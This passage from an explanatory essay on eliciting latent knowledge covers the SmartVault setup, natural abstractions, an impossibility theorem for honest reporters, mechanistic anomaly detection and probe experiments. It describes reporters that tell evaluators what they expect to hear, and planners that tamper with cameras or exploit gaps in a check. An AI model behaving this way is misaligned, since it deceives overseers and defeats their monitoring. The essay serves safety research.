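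There is also an argument that convergence must eventually break down, because minds use abstractions only because they can't track everything. A predictor with unlimited computing power could simulate every air molecule in the vault and would not need the concept of a diamond. Models' concepts might therefore become more familiar as the models improve, then stranger as they improve further. If so, it matters whether the dangerous models still have familiar concepts. Experiments on weaker models could show a trend towards human concepts without showing where it reverses.

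The example of a box of gas suggests that the familiar range could be very wide. Suppose someone knows roughly how all the particles are moving and wants to predict the speed of particle 57 a long time later. Collisions magnify tiny errors, so the best available forecast is a standard statistical distribution that depends on the average energy. A much more intelligent predictor with slightly better measurements can't improve on it. Energy remains the right concept until a predictor knows the starting conditions almost perfectly and can simulate every collision.

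Diamonds and windows are less clear-cut cases than energy. Physics conserves energy exactly, but someone can cut or replace a diamond. Wentworth's early theorem about resampling was also proved only for infinitely many variables, and the world contains only finitely many diamonds and windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner raise a similar objection about distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases all trace of it before it reaches another galaxy. A theory of what survives at infinite distance would therefore treat the gear's speed as irrelevant.

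Wentworth agreed that the theory had to handle finite cases, and later said doing so was harder than he had expected. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents answers part of the objection, since it works with two observables and bounds the error. It doesn't show that trained models will have natural latents.

Chan, Lang and Jenner found other gaps between the theorems and the hypothesis. No theorem implied that different minds converge, that natural abstractions are discrete, or that the information relevant far away has a summary much smaller than the system itself. Wentworth had described this last claim as "basically proven" if his proofs held up, but later admitted he had been overexcited. The critics thought the theorems were not significant evidence for the main claims, which people should judge mostly by intuition, examples and experiments.

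They still thought it would be very valuable to know whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, interpretability research is more likely to succeed. If not, developers might put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts.

Wentworth at least partly agrees that his hypothesis is a bet. *Natural Abstractions* quotes him as calling it "mainly an empirical claim" that needs testing in the real world, so he allows that it could be false. Yet the online review's entry *Natural abstractions* lists the agenda's target as "Worst Case". That label fits the translation theorem better than the hypothesis, because the theorem covers every predictor whose latents meet its conditions, however strange the rest of the predictor is. Whether a particular predictor meets those conditions is an empirical question, and ARC's breaker would describe one that doesn't.

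### Extending a human concept to new cases

Another objection is that any automatic method for matching human and machine concepts would accomplish so much that it is hard to believe it could work. This objection applies both to a trained reporter and to a tool that finds the predictor's diamond variable.

Let C be a set of cases in which "Is the diamond in the vault?" has an objective answer, and let E be a smaller set of easy cases that people can label perfectly. The method receives labels from E and a predictor whose computation contains the information it needs. It must return a reporter that meets two conditions:

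- The reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- The reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside E.

These conditions sound modest, but a method that satisfied them could build on its own results. Because the reporter's "yes" answers are always right, the new cases can join the easy set. The method can then run again, perhaps with different sensors and a new predictor:

E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …

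If a suitable predictor exists for every easy set that doesn't yet cover all of C, the method can keep extending the easy set until it does. It would then have answered every question in C correctly, starting from a small set of labels.

The argument's proponents find this implausible because people extend their concepts to suit their purposes. For instance, organisers of a paragliding event may need to separate licensed from unlicensed pilots. When a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence, the organisers can sensibly adjust the categories in several ways, and they choose one that suits their goals.

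Or suppose that surgery turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would all look healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would still be fine for its owner. To extend both "healthy" and "diamond" correctly to these cases, a method would need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds. Its labels covered only plain facts, so it is hard to see where that information would come from. The proponents hoped to turn the puzzle into a proof that such methods are impossible, but they had not found a formal contradiction.

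The argument goes too far when applied to narrow elicitation, because C was supposed to contain only cases with an objective answer. That excludes any case where the meaning of "healthy" depends on what people want. If C includes those cases, the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists becomes much stronger, and its strange consequences are less surprising. The SmartVault's owner doesn't need an answer for every conceivable arrangement of atoms. The reporter could answer "ambiguous" in difficult cases, and the planner could choose a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe. A theft behind a flawless screen is hard for people to label, but it isn't ambiguous, because the diamond is definitely gone.

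Recognising ambiguity can be difficult. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the dog was obviously healthy. A reporter that could stop at ambiguous cases might therefore need some of the same information about values that, according to the argument, is missing.

Repeating the process may also never reach some cases. Suppose a method can classify essays of up to 100,000 characters by topic. In each round, it learns to handle essays with one more blank space at the end by deleting that space and classifying the rest. It can keep adding new cases forever without ever learning to classify a longer essay that doesn't end in a blank space.

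Mistakes would also accumulate. If each round independently has a 99% chance of adding no errors, the chance of completing 100 rounds without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Combining predictors that use different sensors could make each round more reliable, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Repetition can't add information missing from the labels, the predictor and the method's assumptions. A preference for natural abstractions would be one such assumption, and it could settle some cases that the labels don't. If every unlicensed pilot in the training set happened to have a short surname, the preference would favour "unlicensed" over "short surname". It would help less with the dog, because "has working organs" and "can survive on available food" are both natural ways to extend "healthy".

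## Can an honest reporter be trained without defining the model's concepts?

ARC hoped to train an honest reporter without first defining the concepts inside the predictor. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest reporter. These methods reward an AI for answers that an evaluator judges correct, and give developers no other way to rule out a dishonest system that earns the same reward.

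### What the theorem assumes

Friedl and colleagues represent the AI's surroundings as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables whose arrows show what affects what. It includes the AI's decisions and the score that training tries to raise. The SmartVault would need at least five variables:

- Y is whether the diamond is in the room.
- X is the footage and any other evidence.
- D is the AI's answer to the question about the diamond.
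- E is the evaluator's best guess about the diamond.
- U is the training score, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

The score can't depend directly on Y, because the developers never observe Y. The AI may know more than they do even with no extra data. For example, a drone might send its laser range readings to both its AI and a person. The person sees a meaningless cloud of points, while the AI can work out the shapes of nearby objects.

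An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it matches the actual value of Y, and honest if it is the value the AI considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will make some honest decisions that are wrong. By this definition, a reporter that gives the diamond a 51% chance of being safe can honestly answer "yes" when asked if it is safe, so the vault's owner might want to ask for the probability too.

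Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine the value of Y is honest exactly when it is truthful. In those cases, developers can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, but only where they can check the answers.

### Mistakes that the AI can predict

Suppose the AI detects a trick that evaluators miss 30% of the time. Its best guess is that the diamond is gone and that the evaluators will conclude the same. Answering honestly has an expected score of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for saying that the diamond is safe.

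If evaluators miss the trick 70% of the time, those scores swap. An AI that maximises its expected score will then say the diamond is safe, even though it expects otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable and prove that if the training situations include even one, every AI that answers optimally throughout training is dishonest. Such an AI is an "evaluation simulator", which extends ARC's human simulator to include evaluators who aren't human.

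Christiano and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the effect of mistaken labels. Developers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, and train an AI critic to point out how those people might be wrong. They could also look for the few examples that most influence the reporter's behavior in confusing cases, then relabel or discard them. If a reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn to answer honestly, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

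### Why perfect feedback is not enough

The main theorem assumes that evaluators make no mistakes during training. It also assumes that they would make some in a situation outside the training set, such as a theft behind a flawless screen. Consider two possible scores:

U_true = 1 if D = Y, and 0 otherwise

U_eval = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

The proof has four steps:

1. In every training situation, the evaluator's best guess is the same as the best guess about the truth. The same answers therefore maximise both scores.
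2. Behind the flawless screen, the two best guesses differ, so an answer that maximises one score does badly on the other.
3. Consider an AI that maximises U_eval in every situation. It performs perfectly in training but repeats the evaluator's mistake behind the screen.
4. If the training method might produce any AI that performs perfectly in training, it might produce this one.

The last step depends on what Friedl and colleagues call indifference. A training method is indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. This is a strong assumption, and the proof is short once it is made. Even if gradient descent strongly favours honest reporters, developers who don't know that it does cannot be certain what they have trained.

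The theorem therefore limits what developers can guarantee, and leaves open how often training would succeed. To see what it would take to be fairly confident, compare the probabilities of the two reporters before and after training:

P(honest | labels) / P(simulator | labels) = P(honest) / P(simulator)

The ratio stays the same because both reporters match every label. If developers initially think the honest reporter is four times as likely as the other, and these are the only two candidates, its probability is 80% whether they have seen one label or a million. Any further confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how training shapes networks. The natural abstraction hypothesis could also provide it, if it gave developers a reason to expect the honest reporter to be easier to learn.

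Better evaluators would help in more situations, but the theorem still applies unless they are right in every situation that might arise. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, so that it will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This still relies on the model extrapolating as intended.

Auctions can elicit honest bids, but they don't offer a way round the theorem for a deployed AI. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works only if the auctioneer hands over the object each time. A deployed AI may receive no reward for an honest answer, so Friedl and colleagues want training to produce honesty that continues when nobody is scoring.

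Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2021 without a theorem. They wrote that using "information beyond the behavior seems necessary", because many reporters would score well in training and some would then behave badly elsewhere. Their penalties on complexity and computation time were attempts to use such information. A penalty that reliably favoured the honest reporter would remove the indifference that the theorem requires, even if nobody had defined "diamond". Friedl and colleagues likewise suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work.

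The theorem also shows that the problem can arise without mismatched concepts. The evaluation simulator appears even though the theorem assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. A perfect dictionary between human and machine concepts would therefore not make training on labels safe, although developers who could also read the AI's variables might not need to train a reporter on labels.

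### Choosing between interpretations

In the easiest case, one neuron in the predictor represents whether the diamond is in the room. Researchers could find it by inspection, or train a reporter that is strongly penalized for using more than a few neurons. They might still confuse it with a neuron for what people believe about the diamond, but Christiano and colleagues thought the connections to other neurons might distinguish the two.

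The problem is hard when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's variables, perhaps one more complicated than the predictor itself. A flexible reporter can then create the structure researchers are looking for. To catch this, researchers would have to check that their interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent with each other, and judge whether each interpretation found a concept already in the network or created it.

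Christiano and colleagues thought that fully defining those checks would be a plausible solution to ELK. Without a full definition, researchers would have methods that worked on some networks, but no way of knowing whether they would work on more powerful ones. A complete set of checks would also come close to what Wentworth calls a pointer, since it would find the right match for a human concept in a predictor. The remaining difference is that Wentworth wants a reason to trust the match under strong optimisation, while ARC's builder would first test the checks against every counterexample the breaker could think of.

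Methods that look inside the network still need such checks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that methods for locating a language model's knowledge without labels could pick out some other prominent feature instead.

The difficulty can also be described in terms of logic, with the teacher's answers as a set of sentences and the reporter as a dictionary that assigns each word to something in the predictor's network. Training searches for a dictionary that makes the sentences true. One logician has objected that many dictionaries could do this, including some that match "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. The objection holds even if every reporter is an honest translator, in the sense that it never changes a true statement into a false one, because an honest translator can still have the wrong dictionary.

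More labels eliminate matches that arise by chance. Suppose a network has one million yes-or-no features unrelated to the diamond, each of which agrees with any given label half the time. After 20 labels, about one feature will still agree with all of them. If the reporter may also combine two features, answering "yes" when exactly one of them is active, about 477,000 pairs will agree with all 20 labels. After 50 labels, probably no feature or pair will still match by chance.

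Labels do not rule out dictionaries that systematically match the teacher's answers. One such dictionary maps "diamond" to the predictor's model of what the teacher believes. Another kind of reporter works out what the teacher would say and then builds a dictionary that makes it true. For example, it might match "the diamond is in the room" to an active feature whenever the teacher would say "yes", and to an inactive one whenever the teacher would say "no". Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem makes this approach more plausible, because it shows that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians know how to construct one.

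Requiring the dictionary to stay the same across episodes would exclude this example, but a single, very long dictionary could have much the same effect. The teacher's sentences do not determine which interpretation is intended.

The logician's remedy does not need a mathematical definition. Interpretability experts would explain chosen pieces of the network, and the reporter would learn to do the same, starting with small pieces and moving on to larger ones. The reporter would also see how each piece had changed during training. If the predictor was about to learn to recognise cats, the experts could watch for a new group of neurons that responded to cats, and track it as the network grew.

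This would make the reporter use the network's structure, but the reporter would also copy any systematic mistakes the experts made. The theorem's reasoning applies here too, with the experts as evaluators. If they would misread some part of a future predictor, training might produce a reporter that predicts their misreading.

### A few facts in place of a definition

Christiano and colleagues considered a way to specify a concept without defining it completely. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, people may not know which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, but they know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle. Developers could search for a function of the predictor's variables that identifies something with these properties, then check whether it also fits other things people know about diamonds.

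A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, which would make this description much shorter than a human simulator that includes everything people know. It would also avoid the problem ARC raises, that the direct translator grows too long, because the search would reconstruct the complicated translation from a short description.

The search must still exclude the human simulator, since people's beliefs about diamonds also fit the known facts. Christiano and colleagues hoped that machine learning could find a family of functions that excluded it, but they did not know whether such a family existed. If one does, developers could train an honest reporter with a partial description of the diamond and a general rule for completing it. That would weaken the claim that developers need exact definitions of individual concepts.

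### Why an answer is consistent

The proposal that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021 was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. People expect a dropped object to fall, and they expect that a diamond in the room at ten minutes will probably still be there at eleven. The direct translator and the human simulator can both give answers that meet these expectations. The direct translator's answers do so because the predictor already represents a world in which diamonds stay put, while the human simulator's do so largely because it searches for a story that people would find consistent.

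This proposal grew out of narrow elicitation, which asks only whether the ordinary explanation for an observation is true, as in the example of the replaced chair. Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to a strawberry that an AI has built on a plate. People may disagree about which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but it is much clearer whether this one came from a strawberry plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant. Eventually the history reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Tracing this history avoids the need to define "strawberry" precisely enough to classify every possible copy.

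Christiano and colleagues described a reason as a way of verifying that a model probably has some property. The least informative reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation many times and observing that the property holds. A better reason might be that a neuron representing the diamond's presence at ten minutes is strongly connected to one representing its presence at eleven.

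Developers could prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, and use that reason to judge how strong the consistency is as evidence. Suppose the odds that a random reporter has matched the concepts correctly are one in a billion, and it then satisfies 12 independent human expectations, each of which a wrong reporter would satisfy one time in ten. This multiplies the odds by 10¹², to about 1,000 to one in favour of a correct match.

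If the reporter satisfied all 12 expectations because of a search for consistent answers, it would have done so whether or not its concepts matched. The evidence then multiplies the odds by one, leaving them at one in a billion.

Christiano and colleagues admitted they had no good answer to the question "what are reasons?" They also expected this approach to run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had studied for years, but hoped that having two specific reporters to tell apart would make those problems easier.

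### Heuristic arguments

ARC then looked for a formal account of explanation. It wanted what it called a heuristic argument, something between a mathematical proof and a sample of outputs. A proof would be too demanding, because one can rarely be certain how a large network will behave without running it. Sampling many outputs is easy but reveals little about the mechanism that produces them.

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the main idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). When nobody has given a reason to think that two quantities are related, the default estimate treats them as independent:

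E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

E denotes the average. Pointing out a relationship can then change the estimate, which, unlike the conclusion of a proof, stays open to further revision. The researchers listed properties that a good general procedure for making such estimates should have, but knew of none that had them all.

To apply this to the vault, suppose that the diamond is in the room in 90% of training episodes. Each of two cameras shows a diamond 99% of the time when it is there and 1% of the time when it is not. Each camera therefore shows a diamond in 89.2% of episodes. If the cameras were independent, both would show one in 79.6% of episodes:

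0.892 × 0.892 ≈ 0.796

The actual figure is 88.2%, so something must explain the difference. Let d be a variable inside the predictor that is 1 when the diamond is in the room and 0 when it is not. Once an argument points out that both forecasts depend on d, the estimate becomes correct:

0.9 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.01² ≈ 0.882

The variable d plays the role of the latent in Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition, because the cameras are independent given d. A search for explanations could therefore find something very like a natural abstraction. But nobody has to recognise d as the diamond, and an explanation could use thousands of separate variables if the predictor worked that way.

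### How an unusual explanation would reveal tampering

ARC's plan for using such explanations is called mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for a familiar output that has an unfamiliar cause inside the model. For the SmartVault, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect episodes in which they are confident that the diamond was safe or visibly gone.
2. They find an explanation for why the predictor's camera forecasts agree in those episodes.
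3. The planner proposes a new plan, and the predictor forecasts that both cameras will show a diamond.
4. The developers check whether the explanation from training also accounts for this forecast. If not, they reject the plan.

Suppose the new plan removes the diamond and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of each camera. The variable d is now 0. Under the explanation from training, the probability that both cameras show a diamond is then 0.01², or one in 10,000. The predictor gives a probability near one because its forecast takes the screens into account. The explanation from training therefore doesn't account for this forecast, even though the forecast looks ordinary.

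The owner could reject this plan without understanding screens or knowing what d represents. The method also gives some protection against confusing the diamond with viewers' beliefs about it. An explanation must follow the computation that produces the forecast, and a predictor would normally infer viewers' beliefs from the footage, so those beliefs couldn't explain the footage. This protection is weaker if the predictor infers early in its computation that a thief will keep the footage convincing.

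### Where the method could fail

An explanation can be too general. For example, "The predictor applies what it knows about physics to the contents of the room" covers the real diamond and the screens equally well. One remedy is to flag a plan if any adequate explanation of the training forecasts fails to cover it. The explanation based on d doesn't cover the screens, so a plan that uses them would be flagged even though a more general explanation covers them.

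The same rule could flag many harmless plans. Moving the diamond to a safer room might involve a mechanism that no training episode needed. If one plan in 1,000 involves tampering, and the method flags all of these along with 2% of the rest, then out of 100,000 plans it would flag 100 that tamper with the cameras and about 2,000 that do not. The owner could discard all of them if good plans remained. But the owner uses an AI to find unfamiliar plans, and those are most likely to have unfamiliar explanations.

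The training episodes also have to be free of tampering. If some contain tampering that nobody noticed, an adequate explanation of the episodes may need to include it, and the method will then treat similar tampering as normal.

Sometimes two mechanisms may be very different and yet practically impossible to tell apart. A test that Pierre de Fermat discovered offers an illustration. If n is a prime number, and a is a whole number that n does not divide, then

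aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n

561 equals 3 × 11 × 17, so it is not prime, but it passes this test for every a that shares no factor with it. A number can therefore pass because it is prime or because it is one of these exceptions. Fast tests now distinguish the two, but someone who had only Fermat's test could check a thousand values of a and still not know which kind of number it was.

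Christiano used primality testing to explain why this would be a serious problem for ELK. If no simple and efficient test for primes existed, rewarding a network for recognising primes would not help, because gradient descent would have no such test to find. Similarly, if no efficient procedure could distinguish a safe diamond from some form of tampering, all of ARC's earlier training strategies would fail, however strongly the loss rewarded honesty and whether or not anybody had defined "diamond".

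Narrow elicitation may exclude some of these cases, since it covers only what the predictor knows. A predictor that had to represent the screen to forecast the footage already partly distinguishes the two cases. It is less clear what to expect if the forecast comes from a process that never separates them. ARC treated distinguishing mechanisms as part of its own approach and allowed that another solution to ELK might not require it.

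The method also assumes that explanations exist and can be found. ARC's *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025) turned part of this assumption into a conjecture about circuits. A reversible circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits maps each input to a different output. About a million of its inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, roughly 1,000 of these would produce outputs that also ended in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

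So a circuit with none calls for an explanation. ARC conjectured that every such circuit has a fairly short one that a computer can check quickly. The check must also reject every purported explanation for 99% of random circuits. Proving that these explanations exist would not necessarily provide a fast way to find them. For a trained predictor, ARC would need an explanation, a fast way to find it, and some assurance that it separated tampering from normal operation.

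### Which definition does ARC need?

This history can be read as support for Wentworth. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues listed several problems they were not working on, including what it means to really "understand" what a model is doing. ARC started with training methods, but found that the most promising one depended on a concept it could not define. It then spent years trying to formalise explanation, which is close to the problem of what "understanding" a model means.

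Wentworth's argument about optimisation also applies to the new concept. A planner that searches for footage of a diamond, and keeps only plans that pass the check, may find whatever tampering the check is worst at detecting. If the check ignores small gaps in an explanation, the search may favour tampering that falls within those gaps. ARC therefore needs an account of explanation that remains reliable when a planner optimises against it, which is nearly what Wentworth means by a true name.

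ARC needs a definition of "explanation", whereas Wentworth's proposal for ELK was to define "diamond" in terms of the predictor's variables. A definition of explanation would apply equally to diamonds, strawberries and chairs. People would still use the concept of a diamond to choose the training episodes and decide which forecasts to explain, but they would not have to define it or find the variable that represents it.

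The change of direction was also consistent with ARC's policy of waiting until a concrete case calls for a definition. Christiano and colleagues asked about reasons because they needed to tell two reporters apart, and they could judge a proposed definition of explanation by whether it helped them do so. A definition that treated the screen and the diamond as the same mechanism would not help.

The second reading fits the evidence better, but mechanistic anomaly detection only flags anomalies and does not answer questions. It might show that the cameras display a diamond for an unusual reason, which is enough to reject a plan, but the owner could still be unable to find out where the diamond is. To train a reporter that answers that question, ARC would need to return to its earlier idea of judging reporters by the reasons for their consistency, and it would then need an account of what makes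 a reporter's concepts match the predictor's.

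## What do experiments on trained models show?

Christiano and colleagues tested their training methods on paper, and the theorems about natural latents describe idealised agents. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that different networks will share concepts, perhaps closely enough that researchers could match them without labels. ARC worried that a reporter trained on easy cases might give false answers on hard ones. Researchers can now check consequences of both ideas in existing large neural networks.

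### Translating between models without a dictionary

An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two embedding models usually give the same text completely different numbers. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built vec2vec, a system that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's. It trains on one model's embeddings of a million texts and the other model's embeddings of a million different texts, so the training data contains no text embedded by both models.

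This might work for the same reason that two maps of the same three towns can sometimes be matched without names or a compass. If the towns are 30, 40 and 50 km apart, the distances show which dots correspond, but they don't if every town is 40 km from the other two. Vec2vec relies on the same kind of uneven structure. Its training penalises translations that change how similar two texts' embeddings are, or that don't return the original embedding when translated back. It also penalises translations that a second network, trained to detect them, can tell from real embeddings.

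Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new texts and checked whether the nearest embedding in the target model belonged to the same text. They tried 20 pairings of five text models. In six of these, the two models came from the same family, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, accuracy without translation was zero, so these pairings are the real test of the method.

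| Texts translated | Candidates to choose from | Median accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia answers and user queries, as in training | 8,192 | 98% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 96% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 12.5% | 1–60% |
| As in training, but to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 20% | 0–72% |

The first three rows cover the 14 pairings, and the last covers ten pairings with CLIP.

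Jha and colleagues call their findings compelling evidence for a universal structure that text models share. Even the 12.5% for medical records is about 1,000 times better than guessing, so much of the translation must carry over to unfamiliar texts. But the SmartVault's owner most needs the translation to work on unfamiliar cases, where its accuracy falls. The method is also fragile. Training was so unstable that the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. For one pair of models, removing any one of three parts of the training objective lowered accuracy from 91% to zero, as did leaving the settings untuned.

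The vec2vec result supports Wentworth's expectation that different networks organise information in similar ways. It is also relevant to ARC's problem because vec2vec uses no labels, and mistaken human labels reward the human simulator. However, vec2vec translates one summary of a whole text into another, and nobody has used it to find a single variable inside a predictor, such as the location of a diamond. It might also fail in the same way as the map with equal distances. In ordinary episodes, the diamond's presence and people's beliefs about it are related to everything else in almost the same way, so structure alone might not be enough to distinguish them.

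### Are models converging?

Jha and colleagues started from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argued that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. The paper suggested that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compared to Plato's ideal forms. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work, along with the success of merging parts of different networks, as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

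The main evidence for the hypothesis was neighbour overlap. For example, in a set of 1,000 captioned photographs, a vision model can be used to find the ten photographs it represents most similarly to a given one, and a language model to find the ten captions it represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. If three of the ten captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 30%, compared with about 1% by chance. Other measures compare all the distances between items, not just which items are closest.

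Such scores can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 30 layers allow 900, so larger networks have more chances to match by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure how high the scores would be by chance.

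According to a summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared after the correction, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. As models got larger, their representations became more alike in which items were close together, but not in how far apart the items were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, and conclude that global convergence is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), however, calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations,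 which become more numerous as models grow.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with either outcome, because it predicts that models will share particular variables, whereas these measures compare patterns of similarity. Two models could both represent two scenes as close neighbours even if one tracks the diamond with a single variable and the other with thousands of separate rules. Neighbour overlap is therefore encouraging for Wentworth's hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a tool could find a model's representation of the diamond.

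### Convergence through human data

A simpler explanation for any convergence is that people wrote the text these models learn from, and took and described the photographs. A model that predicts captions has to learn human categories, whether or not they are natural ones that any mind would find.

Wentworth's hypothesis predicts convergence for a different reason, that the world itself favours certain summaries. Both explanations predict that language models will resemble one another, so the resemblance doesn't show which is right. The weaker results with CLIP would be expected if shared training material matters, but CLIP also differs from the text models in other ways, such as being built to read much shorter texts.

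A better test would compare language models with models trained on data that nobody had selected or described, such as raw readings from scientific instruments. If the second group also developed concepts that people have names for, human data could not be the reason. The objection that familiar concepts come from human data matters less for a predictor that learns mostly from human text, since its concepts might be familiar either way. It matters more for the SmartVault's predictor, which learns to forecast camera footage, a task that might not require human categories.

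### Truth probes

The simplest reporter that researchers have tested is a linear probe. As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b so that true statements get high scores and false ones low scores. With 4,096 activations, the probe that serves as the reporter has 4,097 parameters, far too few to contain a model of how people think. In that sense, it takes ARC's complexity penalty to an extreme. The probe could still act as a human simulator if the network already had a variable for what people believe, because the probe would only need to read that variable.

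Researchers usually grade probes by their AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements. They were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated versions of the same facts, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always gave false statements higher truth scores than true ones.

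The following example shows how that could happen. These probes may have been tracking whether two names belong together.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do the two names belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Rome is in France | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Rome is not in France | Yes | No |

A probe that reads the last column is always right about the first two statements and always wrong about the other two. Its score on simple statements doesn't reveal this problem. Probes from the middle layers of the same network handled negation well, so a good truth probe existed, but someone who tested only simple statements could easily have chosen a bad one.

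*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, reports that truth probes generalise well, and it uses them to filter out a model's unreliable answers. The two findings are compatible if the choice of layer matters as much as the later work suggests. Together they suggest that language models contain a fairly simple variable for the truth of ordinary statements, as an optimist about natural abstractions would expect. They also show that, as ARC argued, two reporters can match the same training labels and give opposite answers elsewhere.

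### Looking for truth without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to avoid labels in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It looks for a probe whose answers are consistent with each other. Give the probe a statement and its negation, and let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities it assigns to them. The loss for this pair is:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that achieves this by always outputting 0.5 for both. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025.

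Truth satisfies these conditions, but so do other features, such as what people believe. If people believe that the diamond is in the room, they also disbelieve that it isn't, so a probe for their beliefs would have an equally low loss. Such a search can therefore find the wrong feature, as Farquhar and colleagues found in 2023. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ also leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers need at least a little outside information to know which end of the scale means "true".

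This result weakens the hope that consistency alone could identify an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they wanted to know why a reporter is consistent. The result also illustrates the problem of choosing among abstractions, since the wrong feature may be just as real and prominent as the right one.

### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) designed a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 120 + 230 = 450. The researchers made 96 of these quirky models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

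A probe trained only on Alice's answers could learn to report either the truth or whatever the model is about to say. Both strategies are correct for Alice, but they differ for Bob. To make the test resemble ELK, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained and tested on Alice's questions with correct labels scored 0.87. The share of the gap that the best probe recovered was therefore:

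(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ three quarters

So the models still contained a usable record of the right answer even when they gave the wrong one. Probes recovered it best from the middle layers. Probes from later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's mistakes, so the researchers had to choose a layer without looking at Bob's answers. They chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its training task as the best probe from any layer.

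Probes trained with labels did better than contrast-consistent search, which recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Because most of its training needs no labels, contrast-consistent search should have been able to learn from all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, but it recovered only 15% when trained on all of them. In its favour, it rarely learned to copy the model's output.

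Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of the probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged new questions whose pattern was unusual. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. Detection was noticeably worse on three sets of questions where the models behaved similarly for both names, which suggests that it responded at least partly to the change in behavior and not only to the name "Bob".

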